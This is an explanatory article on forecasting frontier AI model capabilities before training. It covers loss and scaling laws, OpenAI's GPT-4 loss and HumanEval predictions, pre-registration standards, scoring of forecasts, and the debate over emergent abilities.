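# Forecasting what a frontier AI model will be able to do before training it

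## What a capability forecast is and when it counts as made in advance

A capability forecast is a dated, checkable statement of what an AI model will be able to do, made before anyone knows the result. Forecasts matter most for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, because nobody has an earlier system of the same strength to examine. A developer could use a reliable forecast to decide whether a training run is worth its cost and which safeguards to have ready when the run ends. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that economists and governments would use one too, for regulation, taxation and safety policy.

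Developers can already closely forecast an unfinished model's loss, the average error it makes when predicting the next piece of a text it did not see in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy from much smaller models. But developers also say they cannot tell which abilities a model will have at a given loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, looked back over its models and wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that their abilities would appear at the loss values where they did. He expects more new abilities from coming models but, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, says OpenAI does not know what they will be.

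### Training stages, loss and scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Post-training follows. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the algorithm makes the behavior that led to success more likely. Pachocki calls the product of pretraining a "compressor" because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He grants that newer algorithms can make the two stages harder to distinguish.

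Loss measures how well pretraining has gone. The developer keeps some text out of training and records the probability p that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss L is the average of −ln p over all those tokens. A loss of 1 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, since e^−1 ≈ 0.37. Some developers report perplexity instead, which is e^L. A loss of 1 is a perplexity of about 2.7, the uncertainty of an even choice among 2.7 tokens. A loss has meaning only for a particular held-out text and a particular way of cutting it into tokens, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that both vary between model families. So a loss forecast has to name its test text, which for GPT-4 was OpenAI's own internal code.

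A scaling law connects the loss to the size of the run. The form that OpenAI used for GPT-4 is

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. The exponent b is negative and sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The positive constant a sets the scale. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is not fully predictable. For example, even a perfect reader cannot be sure of the next word in a novel.

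The floor c comes from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), in which Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues found that the same formula fits models of images, video and mathematics problems. They interpret c as the entropy of the data, or its inherent unpredictability, and aC^b as the remaining gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data could match the data exactly. In the theory developed in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the loss also converges to the entropy rate of the text, which is its average unpredictability per token.

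For language, Henighan and colleagues use no floor and take b = −0.048 from the results of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They measure compute in petaflop-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Under their law, a run of 3,470 petaflop-days ends with a loss of 1.74, and a run ten times as large ends with 1.56. Each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 10%. They left out the floor because they could not estimate it meaningfully even with the largest language models of 2020. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki still lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses.

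A small fall in loss can be a large improvement when the loss is near its floor, c. If c were 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would cut the total loss by only an eighth, but it would halve the part the model could still reduce. Henighan and colleagues saw something similar in image models, which kept getting better at classifying pictures after their loss had almost stopped falling.

To forecast the loss of a large run, the developer trains a series of small models by the method it will use for the large one, measures the loss of each on the same held-out text, fits a, b and c to the results, and puts the large run's planned compute into the formula.

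### Why a known loss leaves the abilities open

Most people want to know about downstream capability, which is performance on a task people care about, such as writing a working program. The loss is an average over every token in the held-out text, and very few of those tokens bear on any one task. Schaeffer and colleagues show how the connection between loss and task performance weakens even in a multiple-choice test with four options. A model that puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct answer gets the question right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the three wrong answers, but gets it wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A forecaster who knows only the 0.4 therefore can't tell whether the model will answer correctly. Emergent capabilities, which are absent or unmeasurable in smaller models and appear in larger ones, are even harder to forecast because the small runs supply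 no trend to extend.

Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that a developer or user applies to bring out what a model can do, adds a further gap. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases what a model can do without changing its loss, as Pachocki acknowledges in the list that Mint reprinted. Reinforcement learning doesn't change pretraining loss either, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he put OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 at about the same loss but at 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. A forecast that a model will solve 60% of some set of problems therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies how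 many attempts the model gets, with which tools and after how much post-training.

Developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Deep learning researchers work this way at every scale. They change something, train the model, and keep the change if the score improves. They usually justify this with Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods able to use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge of the problem. But trial and error is expensive at the frontier. OpenAI wrote that extensive tuning of a model as large as GPT-4 is not feasible, so its engineers worked on methods that would behave the same way in small and large runs. That work let them forecast the loss and some coding results, but they learned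 much else about the model only by testing it.

### What makes a forecast pre-registered

Pre-registration means recording a prediction and the method for checking it before seeing the result, in a place where the author cannot change them. Medical researchers do this for clinical trials because someone who has seen the data can, without meaning to deceive anyone, settle on the outcome that came out well. A developer faces a similar risk when choosing among a few dozen benchmarks for a finished model.

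A pre-registered forecast needs a fixed date and a stated quantity with a range or a probability attached. Its author should also state what information was available on that date. Press coverage of large training runs in late 2024 shows why the quantity matters. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts a Bloomberg report that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, along with reports of trouble at Anthropic and OpenAI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, replied that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and scaled as it should. Because the expectations were internal, outsiders had no number to check either account against.

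The forecast also needs to specify how it will be checked, in enough detail that a stranger could carry out the check. That means fixing the benchmark version, the elicitation method, the scoring rule and preferably who will run the test. Otherwise the author can quietly change what counts as meeting the prediction.

The last requirement is a record outside the author's control. A dispute shows why, although it concerned a schedule rather than a capability. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original November date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. The critic still believes that something moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement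 carries legal risk. A record can therefore earn some trust if its author would face consequences for falsifying it.

A company that wants to hide its forecast from competitors can publish a cryptographic hash of it before the training run and release the document afterward. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the document. It proves that the document existed when the hash was published, but not that the company made no other forecasts, so the method works only if the company commits in advance to releasing every forecast it makes.

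### Before, during and after the run

People make predictions about a model at four different moments, and what a prediction is good for depends heavily on which.

| Moment | What the forecaster can use | Decisions still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the run | Small models, scaling laws, earlier large models | Whether to train, at what size, under what security |
| During the run | Also the loss so far and tests of unfinished versions | Whether to stop or pause, how to do the post-training |
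| After training, before testing | Also the final loss | What to test for, who may use the model, whether to release it |
| After release | Also published scores and users' experience | Whether to restrict or withdraw the model, what to build next |

Only a forecast made before the training run can inform the decision to train. Once the run is under way, the developer has committed the computers, and a model of uncertain ability exists that staff may misuse or outsiders may steal. Later forecasts are easier to get right and are still useful. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company that expects a strong model can prepare harder tests and tighter access.

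A forecast can be made later than the date of the evidence it uses, which complicates the table. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. It also registered predictions for a coding test before training finished, again using information it had before the start. If OpenAI's account of what its forecasters had looked at is accurate, these predictions are as good a test of the forecasting method as predictions made the day before training began, but they came too late to inform the decision to train GPT-4.

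A backtest is further from a forecast made in advance, because it checks a forecasting method on results that its author already knew when designing it. Typically the author takes a family of finished models, fits a curve to the smaller ones and compares the extended curve with the results of the larger ones. This takes few resources, anyone with public models can repeat it, and a method that fails isn't worth pursuing. But the author knew the results when choosing the formula, the benchmarks and the models to exclude, and other formulas that failed may go unpublished. The study by Schaeffer and colleagues is also retrospective. They studied five families of models that others had already trained, so they can explain why test scores are hard to predict, but they didn't test a forecast.

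Matching known abilities to known loss values is weaker still, because it involves no prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the axis of OpenAI's 2026 chart (quoted by Mowshowitz).

### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure of a single-number forecast is its error, the difference between forecast and result. Suppose a developer forecasts a loss of 0.90 and gets 0.92, an error of about 2%. If the previous model's loss was 0.95, the developer expected an improvement of 0.05 and got 0.03, so it missed two fifths of the gain. The error is also large when measured in compute, because the exponent in the scaling law is small. With b = −0.048 and no floor, the law gives a loss of 0.92 at about 63% of the compute that gives 0.90. Small percentage errors in loss are easy to achieve, so a forecast should at least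 be more accurate than guessing that the new model will match the old one.

Forecasts that give a range need a different check, called coverage, which is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the result. If a forecaster issues many 80% intervals, about 80% of them should contain the result. A much lower share shows overconfidence. A much higher share shows that the ranges are too wide to be useful, since an interval from 0 to 100% on a benchmark always contains the result. Checking coverage requires many forecasts. With only ten independent 80% intervals, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have six or fewer contain the result about 12% of the time.

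Yes-or-no claims, such as "the model will solve at least half of this benchmark", suit the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, averaged over all the claims. If a forecaster gives three claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first comes true, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the score is their average, 0.18. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the chance is p gets the best expected score by stating exactly p. Schaeffer and colleagues, who apply the score to models' answers, add up the squared differences over every possible outcome. This doubles the score for a yes-or-no claim, so scores from two sources may not be comparable.

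Coverage and the Brier score work best with many independent forecasts, but a developer trains few frontier models. Although a training run can test forecasts for dozens of benchmarks, those forecasts tend to be right or wrong together, because one mistaken assumption about post-training will shift most of them in the same direction.

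## OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a comparison of some of the model's results with the company's earlier predictions. It had forecast the model's loss and its success on a set of programming problems, and most of those predictions were close. OpenAI also gave an example of a task on which smaller models' results had been a misleading guide to GPT-4's.

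The forecasts started as an engineering check. A large run that is set up properly should reach the loss predicted from smaller runs, so a loss far from the prediction suggests a bug. OpenAI explains in *GPT-4*, the page announcing the model, that it had rebuilt its training software over two years and trained GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, as a test run. Engineers fixed the bugs they found in that run, and GPT-4 then became the first large model whose training performance OpenAI could predict accurately ahead of time.

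### The loss forecast

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after the training run began. It fitted the scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on its internal code, a large body of text that it knew was not in the training set. OpenAI started with loss because it is less noisy than other measures when models differ greatly in size.

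A forecast that extrapolates this far depends heavily on the formula. Suppose, as an invented example, that the true law is L = 0.5C^(−0.1) + 0.5, where the large run's compute is C = 1. The developer has small models at C = 10^−8, 10^−6 and 10^−4, with losses of 3.65, 2.49 and 1.76. If the developer leaves out the floor c (0.5 here) and fits a plain power law through the two larger models, it gives 3.53 for the smallest one, which is only 3% off, so the fit looks acceptable. But at C = 1 the plain power law gives 0.87, while the true loss is 1.00. OpenAI included a floor, and GPT-4's result suggests that OpenAI's estimate of it was about right.

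It is hard for outsiders to tell how close the forecast came. OpenAI describes the accuracy as high and plots GPT-4's loss next to the fitted curve, but gives no figure for the error. In the invented example, on a graph eight centimeters tall that ran from 3.65 down to 1.00, a point that missed by 0.03 would sit less than a millimeter from the line. Yet 0.03 is about a quarter of the improvement that the last tenfold increase in compute brings. Loss may also have been fairly easy to predict, since a forecaster outside the company reports in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* that he came close using published scaling laws.

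### The forecast for programming problems

Few people outside a laboratory care about loss on OpenAI's code, so the company also tried to predict something easier to interpret. It used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. Each problem describes a function in the Python programming language, and an attempt passes if the model's code gives the right output on a set of tests. The pass rate for a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass. OpenAI found that, across small models, pass rates approximately followed this law:

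−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

To compute the left-hand side, the developer has the model attempt each problem many times, takes the natural logarithm of each problem's pass rate, averages the logarithms over a set of problems (the E, for expected value) and reverses the sign. The result is 0 if the model always succeeds and grows as the pass rates fall. On the right, C is again training compute, and α and k are positive constants that the developer estimates from small models. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks toward 0, so the predicted pass rates rise toward 100%.

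Like loss, the measure averages −log of a probability, here the probability that the model writes a whole working program. That may be why a similar curve fits both. Most benchmark scores don't have this form, which is one reason they are harder to predict than loss. The HumanEval law has no floor term, which implies every problem in the set becomes solvable with enough compute.

Averaging over problems is necessary because a larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one on a particular problem. If a small model fails a problem in every attempt, its measured pass rate is 0, which has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore kept only the problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the benchmark, and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them, or about 25 problems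 per group if the groups were equal in size.

This restriction limits the method to problems that small models sometimes solve. OpenAI hypothesized that the same law holds for the HumanEval problems it excluded, but testing that would require measuring pass rates so low that they are, in its words, "difficult or impossible to estimate".

A second invented example shows how sensitive the forecast is to k. In it, a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute has an average −log(pass rate) of 2.0, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of e^−2, or about 14%. If k is 0.2, a thousandfold increase in compute divides the 2.0 by 1,000^0.2, or about 4.0, giving 0.50 and a predicted pass rate of 61%. If k is 0.15, the divisor is only 2.8 and the predicted pass rate is 49%.

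| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Typical pass rate if k = 0.2 | Typical pass rate if k = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 6% |
| 0.001 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 61% | 49% |
| 10 | 73% | 61% |

The developer has to estimate k from the small models, where the two cases give nearly the same results. At a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the success rates are 4% and 6%. In 100 attempts at a single problem with a true success rate of 5%, chance could easily produce three successes or eight. Averaging over 25 problems removes most of that noise, so a careful developer could tell the two values of k apart. The more serious risk is that k changes somewhere in the thousandfold gap between the largest small model and GPT-4, where the developer has no measurements.

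Fifty small training runs, each using a thousandth of the large run's compute, would together use 5% as much as the large run, and most runs in such a series use much less than a thousandth each. The compute required is therefore not a good reason for a developer to skip this kind of forecast.

OpenAI plotted the result for one group of problems, the third easiest, where GPT-4 scored very close to the prediction. It reports that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI doesn't say how large that miss was or what caused it. The scale may be part of the cause, because it exaggerates small differences near 100%. If the forecast is a 99% pass rate and the result is 95%, the average −log(pass rate) is about five times the predicted value, although most users would barely notice the difference.

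Even a perfect forecast of the average log pass rate would not give the score that people quote, because an average of logarithms corresponds to a geometric mean and published benchmark scores are ordinary averages. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, both means are 50%. If it always solves one and solves the other a quarter of the time, the geometric mean is still 50%, but the ordinary average is 62.5%. OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's score on the whole of HumanEval, which was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

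### A trend that reversed

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. They tested the entries on models whose training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Performance on most of the winning tasks fell with scale in most of the model families they tried.

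Each Hindsight Neglect question describes a bet and asks whether taking it was the right decision. The answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average gain or loss if someone took it many times. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $10 has an expected value of −$44, so taking it is a bad decision even if the person happens to win.

Before the final question, the model sees several solved examples in which people win the good bets and lose the bad ones. The examples are correct, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but misleading, because they fit both the intended rule (judge the bet by its expected value) and a simpler one (judge it by how it turned out). In the final question, the two rules give different answers because the outcome and the expected value disagree. Larger models probably did worse because they were quicker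 to pick up a pattern from the examples, and the simpler pattern was the wrong one. People did not have this problem, and the contractors who checked a sample of the 315 questions agreed with every answer in it.

OpenAI plotted accuracy on this task for GPT-4 and several of its older models, and GPT-4 reversed the decline. A forecaster who extended the downward trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do badly. The result shows that a trend across several model sizes can reverse, but it isn't a failed prediction, because OpenAI doesn't claim to have forecast performance on the task.

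Jason Wei and three colleagues found similar reversals in other models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they tested the eleven prize-winning tasks on larger models, and performance on six of them fell with scale and then recovered. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a prize task that tests whether a model can be tricked by an instruction hidden in its input, where performance improved with scale and then got worse. They conclude that results from small models may not show even the direction of a trend in larger ones.

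The trend also depends on the prompt. When Wei and his colleagues added one worked example to the prompts, performance no longer declined steadily on any of the eleven tasks. It became flat on some and U-shaped on others. Two forecasters testing the same small models with different prompts could therefore have extended opposite trends.

### How well the forecasts meet the standard of pre-registration

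OpenAI writes that it "registered" its HumanEval predictions before training completed, a word that suggests a more formal procedure than the one it describes. It does not say where or on what date it recorded the predictions, and it names no outside body that held a copy. Readers have to trust the company on the date and on what its forecasters had seen. Staff can test an unfinished model on HumanEval during training, and a forecaster who had seen such a score would have a large advantage.

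There is no particular reason to think this happened. OpenAI wanted the predictions partly to find faults in its own training, and an engineer who looks at the result before predicting it learns nothing about those faults. The company therefore has good reason to trust its own numbers, but a regulator or competitor has less, since they would also have to consider what OpenAI gains from appearing to understand its models.

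OpenAI also published few details of the results. It graphed one of the six groups of HumanEval problems and described the other five in a sentence, instead of listing the prediction and result for each. It gave no ranges or probabilities, so nobody can check how well the forecasters judged their own uncertainty. It also did not say whether it had tried and failed to predict other benchmarks.

Outsiders could not repeat the exercise either, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. In its graphs, OpenAI scaled compute so that GPT-4's was 1 and did not give the actual figure. McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4's results on five of their tasks through private correspondence but had no compute figure, so they had to draw GPT-4 as a marker at the edge of each chart.

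The forecasts are decent evidence that performance followed a smooth curve across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only on programming problems that small models sometimes solve. They provide no evidence about abilities that small models lack altogether, which matter most for safety. OpenAI relied on testing to assess dangerous abilities, and engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to probe the model itself.

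### The promise to register forecasts before training

OpenAI ended its discussion of prediction by saying that it planned to refine its methods and "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. On the announcement page, the company also said that forecasting gets far too little attention for its importance to safety, and that it was expanding its work on methods to give society better guidance about future systems.

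This would have improved on what OpenAI did for GPT-4 by covering many abilities instead of one and by fixing the forecast before the run began. But OpenAI did not say that it would publish the predictions it promised to register. Private forecasts for GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra would satisfy the promise, and nobody outside the company would know that they existed. The system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models are not a substitute, because they are safety reports on finished models. They can describe an earlier forecast, as the GPT-4 report did, but they are published too late to serve as forecasts themselves.

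Since 2023, public statements from OpenAI staff have suggested that the company lacks the method the promise depended on. In November 2023, Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the Financial Times that predicting what the next model would be able to do was a guessing game. The interview appeared on 13 November, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023), and Altman also disclosed in it that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. A week earlier, he had said only that the company expected its next flagship model to have more advanced features.

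Altman's remark doesn't contradict the GPT-4 report. OpenAI could forecast loss and pass rates on problems like those in HumanEval, but Altman could not have learned from either forecast what customers would find the next model good for. Still, eight months after the promise, he did not describe a method that covered "various capabilities".

GPT-4 was also unusually easy to forecast, because most of its measured ability came from pretraining, the stage that small runs imitate. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of its exams to the model before and after post-training, and the average score rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed much more, falling from 90.0% to 76.7% on a high-school economics exam and rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper. These exams are short, so some of the change is noise. Later models such as o1 get much more of their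 ability from reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5 was a better opportunity to repeat the GPT-4 exercise, because OpenAI made it mainly by scaling up pretraining. In a roadmap dated 12 February 2025, listed in the analyst Alan D. Thompson's timeline of AI releases, OpenAI announced GPT-4.5 as "our last non-chain-of-thought model" and said that GPT-5 would know when to think for a long time and would be useful for a very wide range of tasks. The roadmap described the kind of product to expect but gave no number that could later be compared with a result. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, published with the model on 27 February, describes it as the company's largest and most knowledgeable model yet and says that OpenAI was still exploring what it could do.

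On 11 April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation about pretraining GPT-4.5. Extracts appear in *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on supercomputing specialist Glenn K. Lockwood's site. One speaker says two features define the GPT models. Developers can predict their loss on held-out text, and a lower loss makes them more intelligent in ways the speaker calls "intangible, amazing, mysterious". Two years after the GPT-4 report, the team still used OpenAI's internal code as its best held-out text.

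Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of automated notes on the same conversation, quotes a team member as saying that the model had nuanced abilities "that were not in anyone's bingo card". Such notes can garble wording, but the remark agrees with Lockwood's extracts. It also agrees with what Jakub Pachocki, who led the pretraining of GPT-4, wrote in November 2026 about abilities whose place on the loss curve OpenAI could not have predicted.

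The conversation shows why repeating the GPT-4 forecast would have been harder, even for a model of this kind. The GPT-4 predictions depended on the small models and the large one going through the same training process. According to Deciphr AI, the GPT-4.5 team began planning about a year before the run and did large trial runs to check which improvements would still work at full scale. Some parts of the work still scaled differently than the team expected, and changes it made during the run helped more than it expected. A forecast made on the first day would therefore have been for a training process that OpenAI later changed.

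A speaker in Lockwood's extracts says that compute was the main limit on OpenAI's models until about GPT-4, but that for GPT-4.5 the main limit was, in some respects, data. A scaling law based only on compute assumes that the developer has enough good text to match the compute. If the developer doesn't, the curve from small runs will overestimate how good the model will be.

OpenAI's internal targets would not have filled the gap. The team describes a convention in which each whole number in a GPT name stands for a hundredfold increase in scale, so GPT-4.5 is a tenfold step from GPT-4. This convention describes only what went into the model. According to Deciphr AI's notes, the project aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, but nobody can say whether OpenAI reached that goal because "smarter" has no unit. By contrast, the GPT-4 law gives a checkable forecast for a tenfold step. In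 the invented example above, with k = 0.2, it predicts a rise from 61% to 73% on that set of problems.

Without such a number, people who looked at GPT-4.5 afterward came to opposite conclusions. The team said users liked the model much more than OpenAI had expected. Lockwood judged that it "turned out to be not very interesting" and did not justify its price, which was fifteen times GPT-4o's per input token. He took the result as the end of the scaling laws, although the speakers he quotes say the loss had remained predictable.

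## Predicting benchmark scores from smaller training runs

OpenAI extrapolated an average of log pass rates for GPT-4, but most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy can stall or jump while the loss falls smoothly. Researchers have used public models to investigate why, and some have identified scores that they can predict from smaller runs.

### From the probability of an answer to a score

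Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the step where a predictable quantity becomes unpredictable. They chose multiple-choice tests, which are easy to score but hard to forecast, and traced the four-step calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score on each question.

1. The model gives the text of the right answer a probability, out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of this probability is the log-likelihood. With the sign reversed, it is the model's loss on that answer.
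2. Exponentiating the log-likelihood gives back the probability itself.
3. The scorer divides this probability by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share among them.
4. The scorer gives a mark of 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't. The average mark over all the questions is the accuracy.

Suppose a question asks which gas plants take from the air for photosynthesis, and the options are carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen. Four models of increasing size might give the following probabilities, which are invented.

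| | Model A (smallest) | Model B | Model C | Model D (largest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 2.81 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "carbon dioxide" | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Probability of "oxygen" | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the other two together | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Share of "carbon dioxide" among the options | 44% | 36% | 42% | 73% |
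| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The loss falls at every step, and the right answer is ten times as probable for model C as for model A. But model A gets the question right and model C gets it wrong, because the probability of "oxygen" grew even faster. Someone who had only the losses of A, B and C could extrapolate a loss of about 0.80 for model D and still not know whether D would answer correctly. They could be sure only if the right answer's predicted probability were above 0.5, since no other option could then be more probable.

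Schaeffer and colleagues found that wrong options tend to gain probability along with the right one as compute grows. A likely reason is that a model learns what kind of answer fits a question before it learns which answer is true. But even among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability on the wrong options differed by many orders of magnitude.

They measured the effect on five families of openly available models and twelve well-known benchmarks. In one family, Pythia, they tested eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of each. They estimated each checkpoint's compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens it had trained on. By this estimate, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens, one of the largest runs in the study,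 took about 10^23 operations.

For every question, they calculated how closely the score followed compute within a model family. One of their measures was a rank correlation, which is 1 if more compute always means a higher score and 0 if the two are unrelated. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood. Step 2 doesn't change this percentage because exponentiating keeps the models in the same order. After step 3, which brings in the wrong options, only about 40% of the questions were above 0.75, and step 4 weakened the relationship between score and compute further. Using the Brier score, which gives partial credit, caused little loss beyond that of step 3 but recovered none of it. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

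These results concern single questions, and a benchmark score can be predictable even when its questions are not. If models start answering each question correctly at an unpredictable amount of compute, the total number of correct answers can still rise smoothly as compute grows. The correlations also miss some predictable questions. If every model in a family answers a question correctly, the question shows no correlation between compute and accuracy, although the result is easy to predict.

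Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that averaging solves the problem. They argue that shifts of probability among wrong options don't cancel out, because a shift matters only if it gives one option enough probability to be chosen. This is a good reason not to calculate a benchmark score from an average log-likelihood, but it is weaker evidence that the score itself is erratic. They suggest fitting a separate curve for each wrong option on each question, but say it is unclear whether these curves would extrapolate accurately.

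### The dispute over emergent capabilities

Researchers were already debating whether a smoothly falling loss can hide sudden gains in ability. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic called the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities paradoxical. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model did so 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a specific ability to forecasting a single day's weather, which is harder than forecasting a seasonal average.

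*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. It collected dozens of examples, with thresholds from about 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^24 training operations.

One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected the way they had designed and trained it, and suggested trying a model of similar size with a different architecture. Google's PaLM, which kept the basic design, later scored well above chance after training with 2.5 × 10^24 operations. GPT-3's developers had built the largest model of the time, but they had seen no improvement with size and didn't foresee that more scale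 would be enough.

The strongest challenge came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability

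accuracy ≈ p^L

For a five-token answer, increasing p from 0.3 to 0.5 raises accuracy from 0.2% to 3%, while the same increase from 0.7 to 0.9 raises it from 17% to 59%. On a graph of accuracy, the model seems to learn nothing for a long time and then learn the task all at once, even though p rises steadily.

A small test makes the illusion stronger, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.2% will usually score zero on a hundred questions and look as if it can't do the task at all.

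"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that apparent jumps in ability can result from how answers are scored. The paper tested this explanation on GPT-3 and its successors with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When it counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jumps turned into steady improvement. When it kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. More than 92% of the published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, used one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. The paper also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image models, where the researchers knew of no earlier reports of them. For example, it counted a reconstructed image as a success only if its error fell below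 a cutoff.

Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact-match scoring can make small, compounding gains look like a sudden jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they had also found that the loss improved among small models whose accuracy was still close to chance. But they thought the choice of score didn't fully explain the jumps, because some occur in classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label. They added that they couldn't use an improving loss to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply.

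Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote that some reported emergent abilities of language models appear to be mirages, but that they were not claiming such abilities are impossible. They could not test several of the models, including PaLM, because the developers kept them private. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

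Later research has not settled whether sudden jumps in ability are real. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), smoother scores remove some of the jumps but not others. One sign of a real jump is that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two separate groups. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, but these changes in a small model's text are quite different from a new ability in a large model. *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the suddenness as contested.

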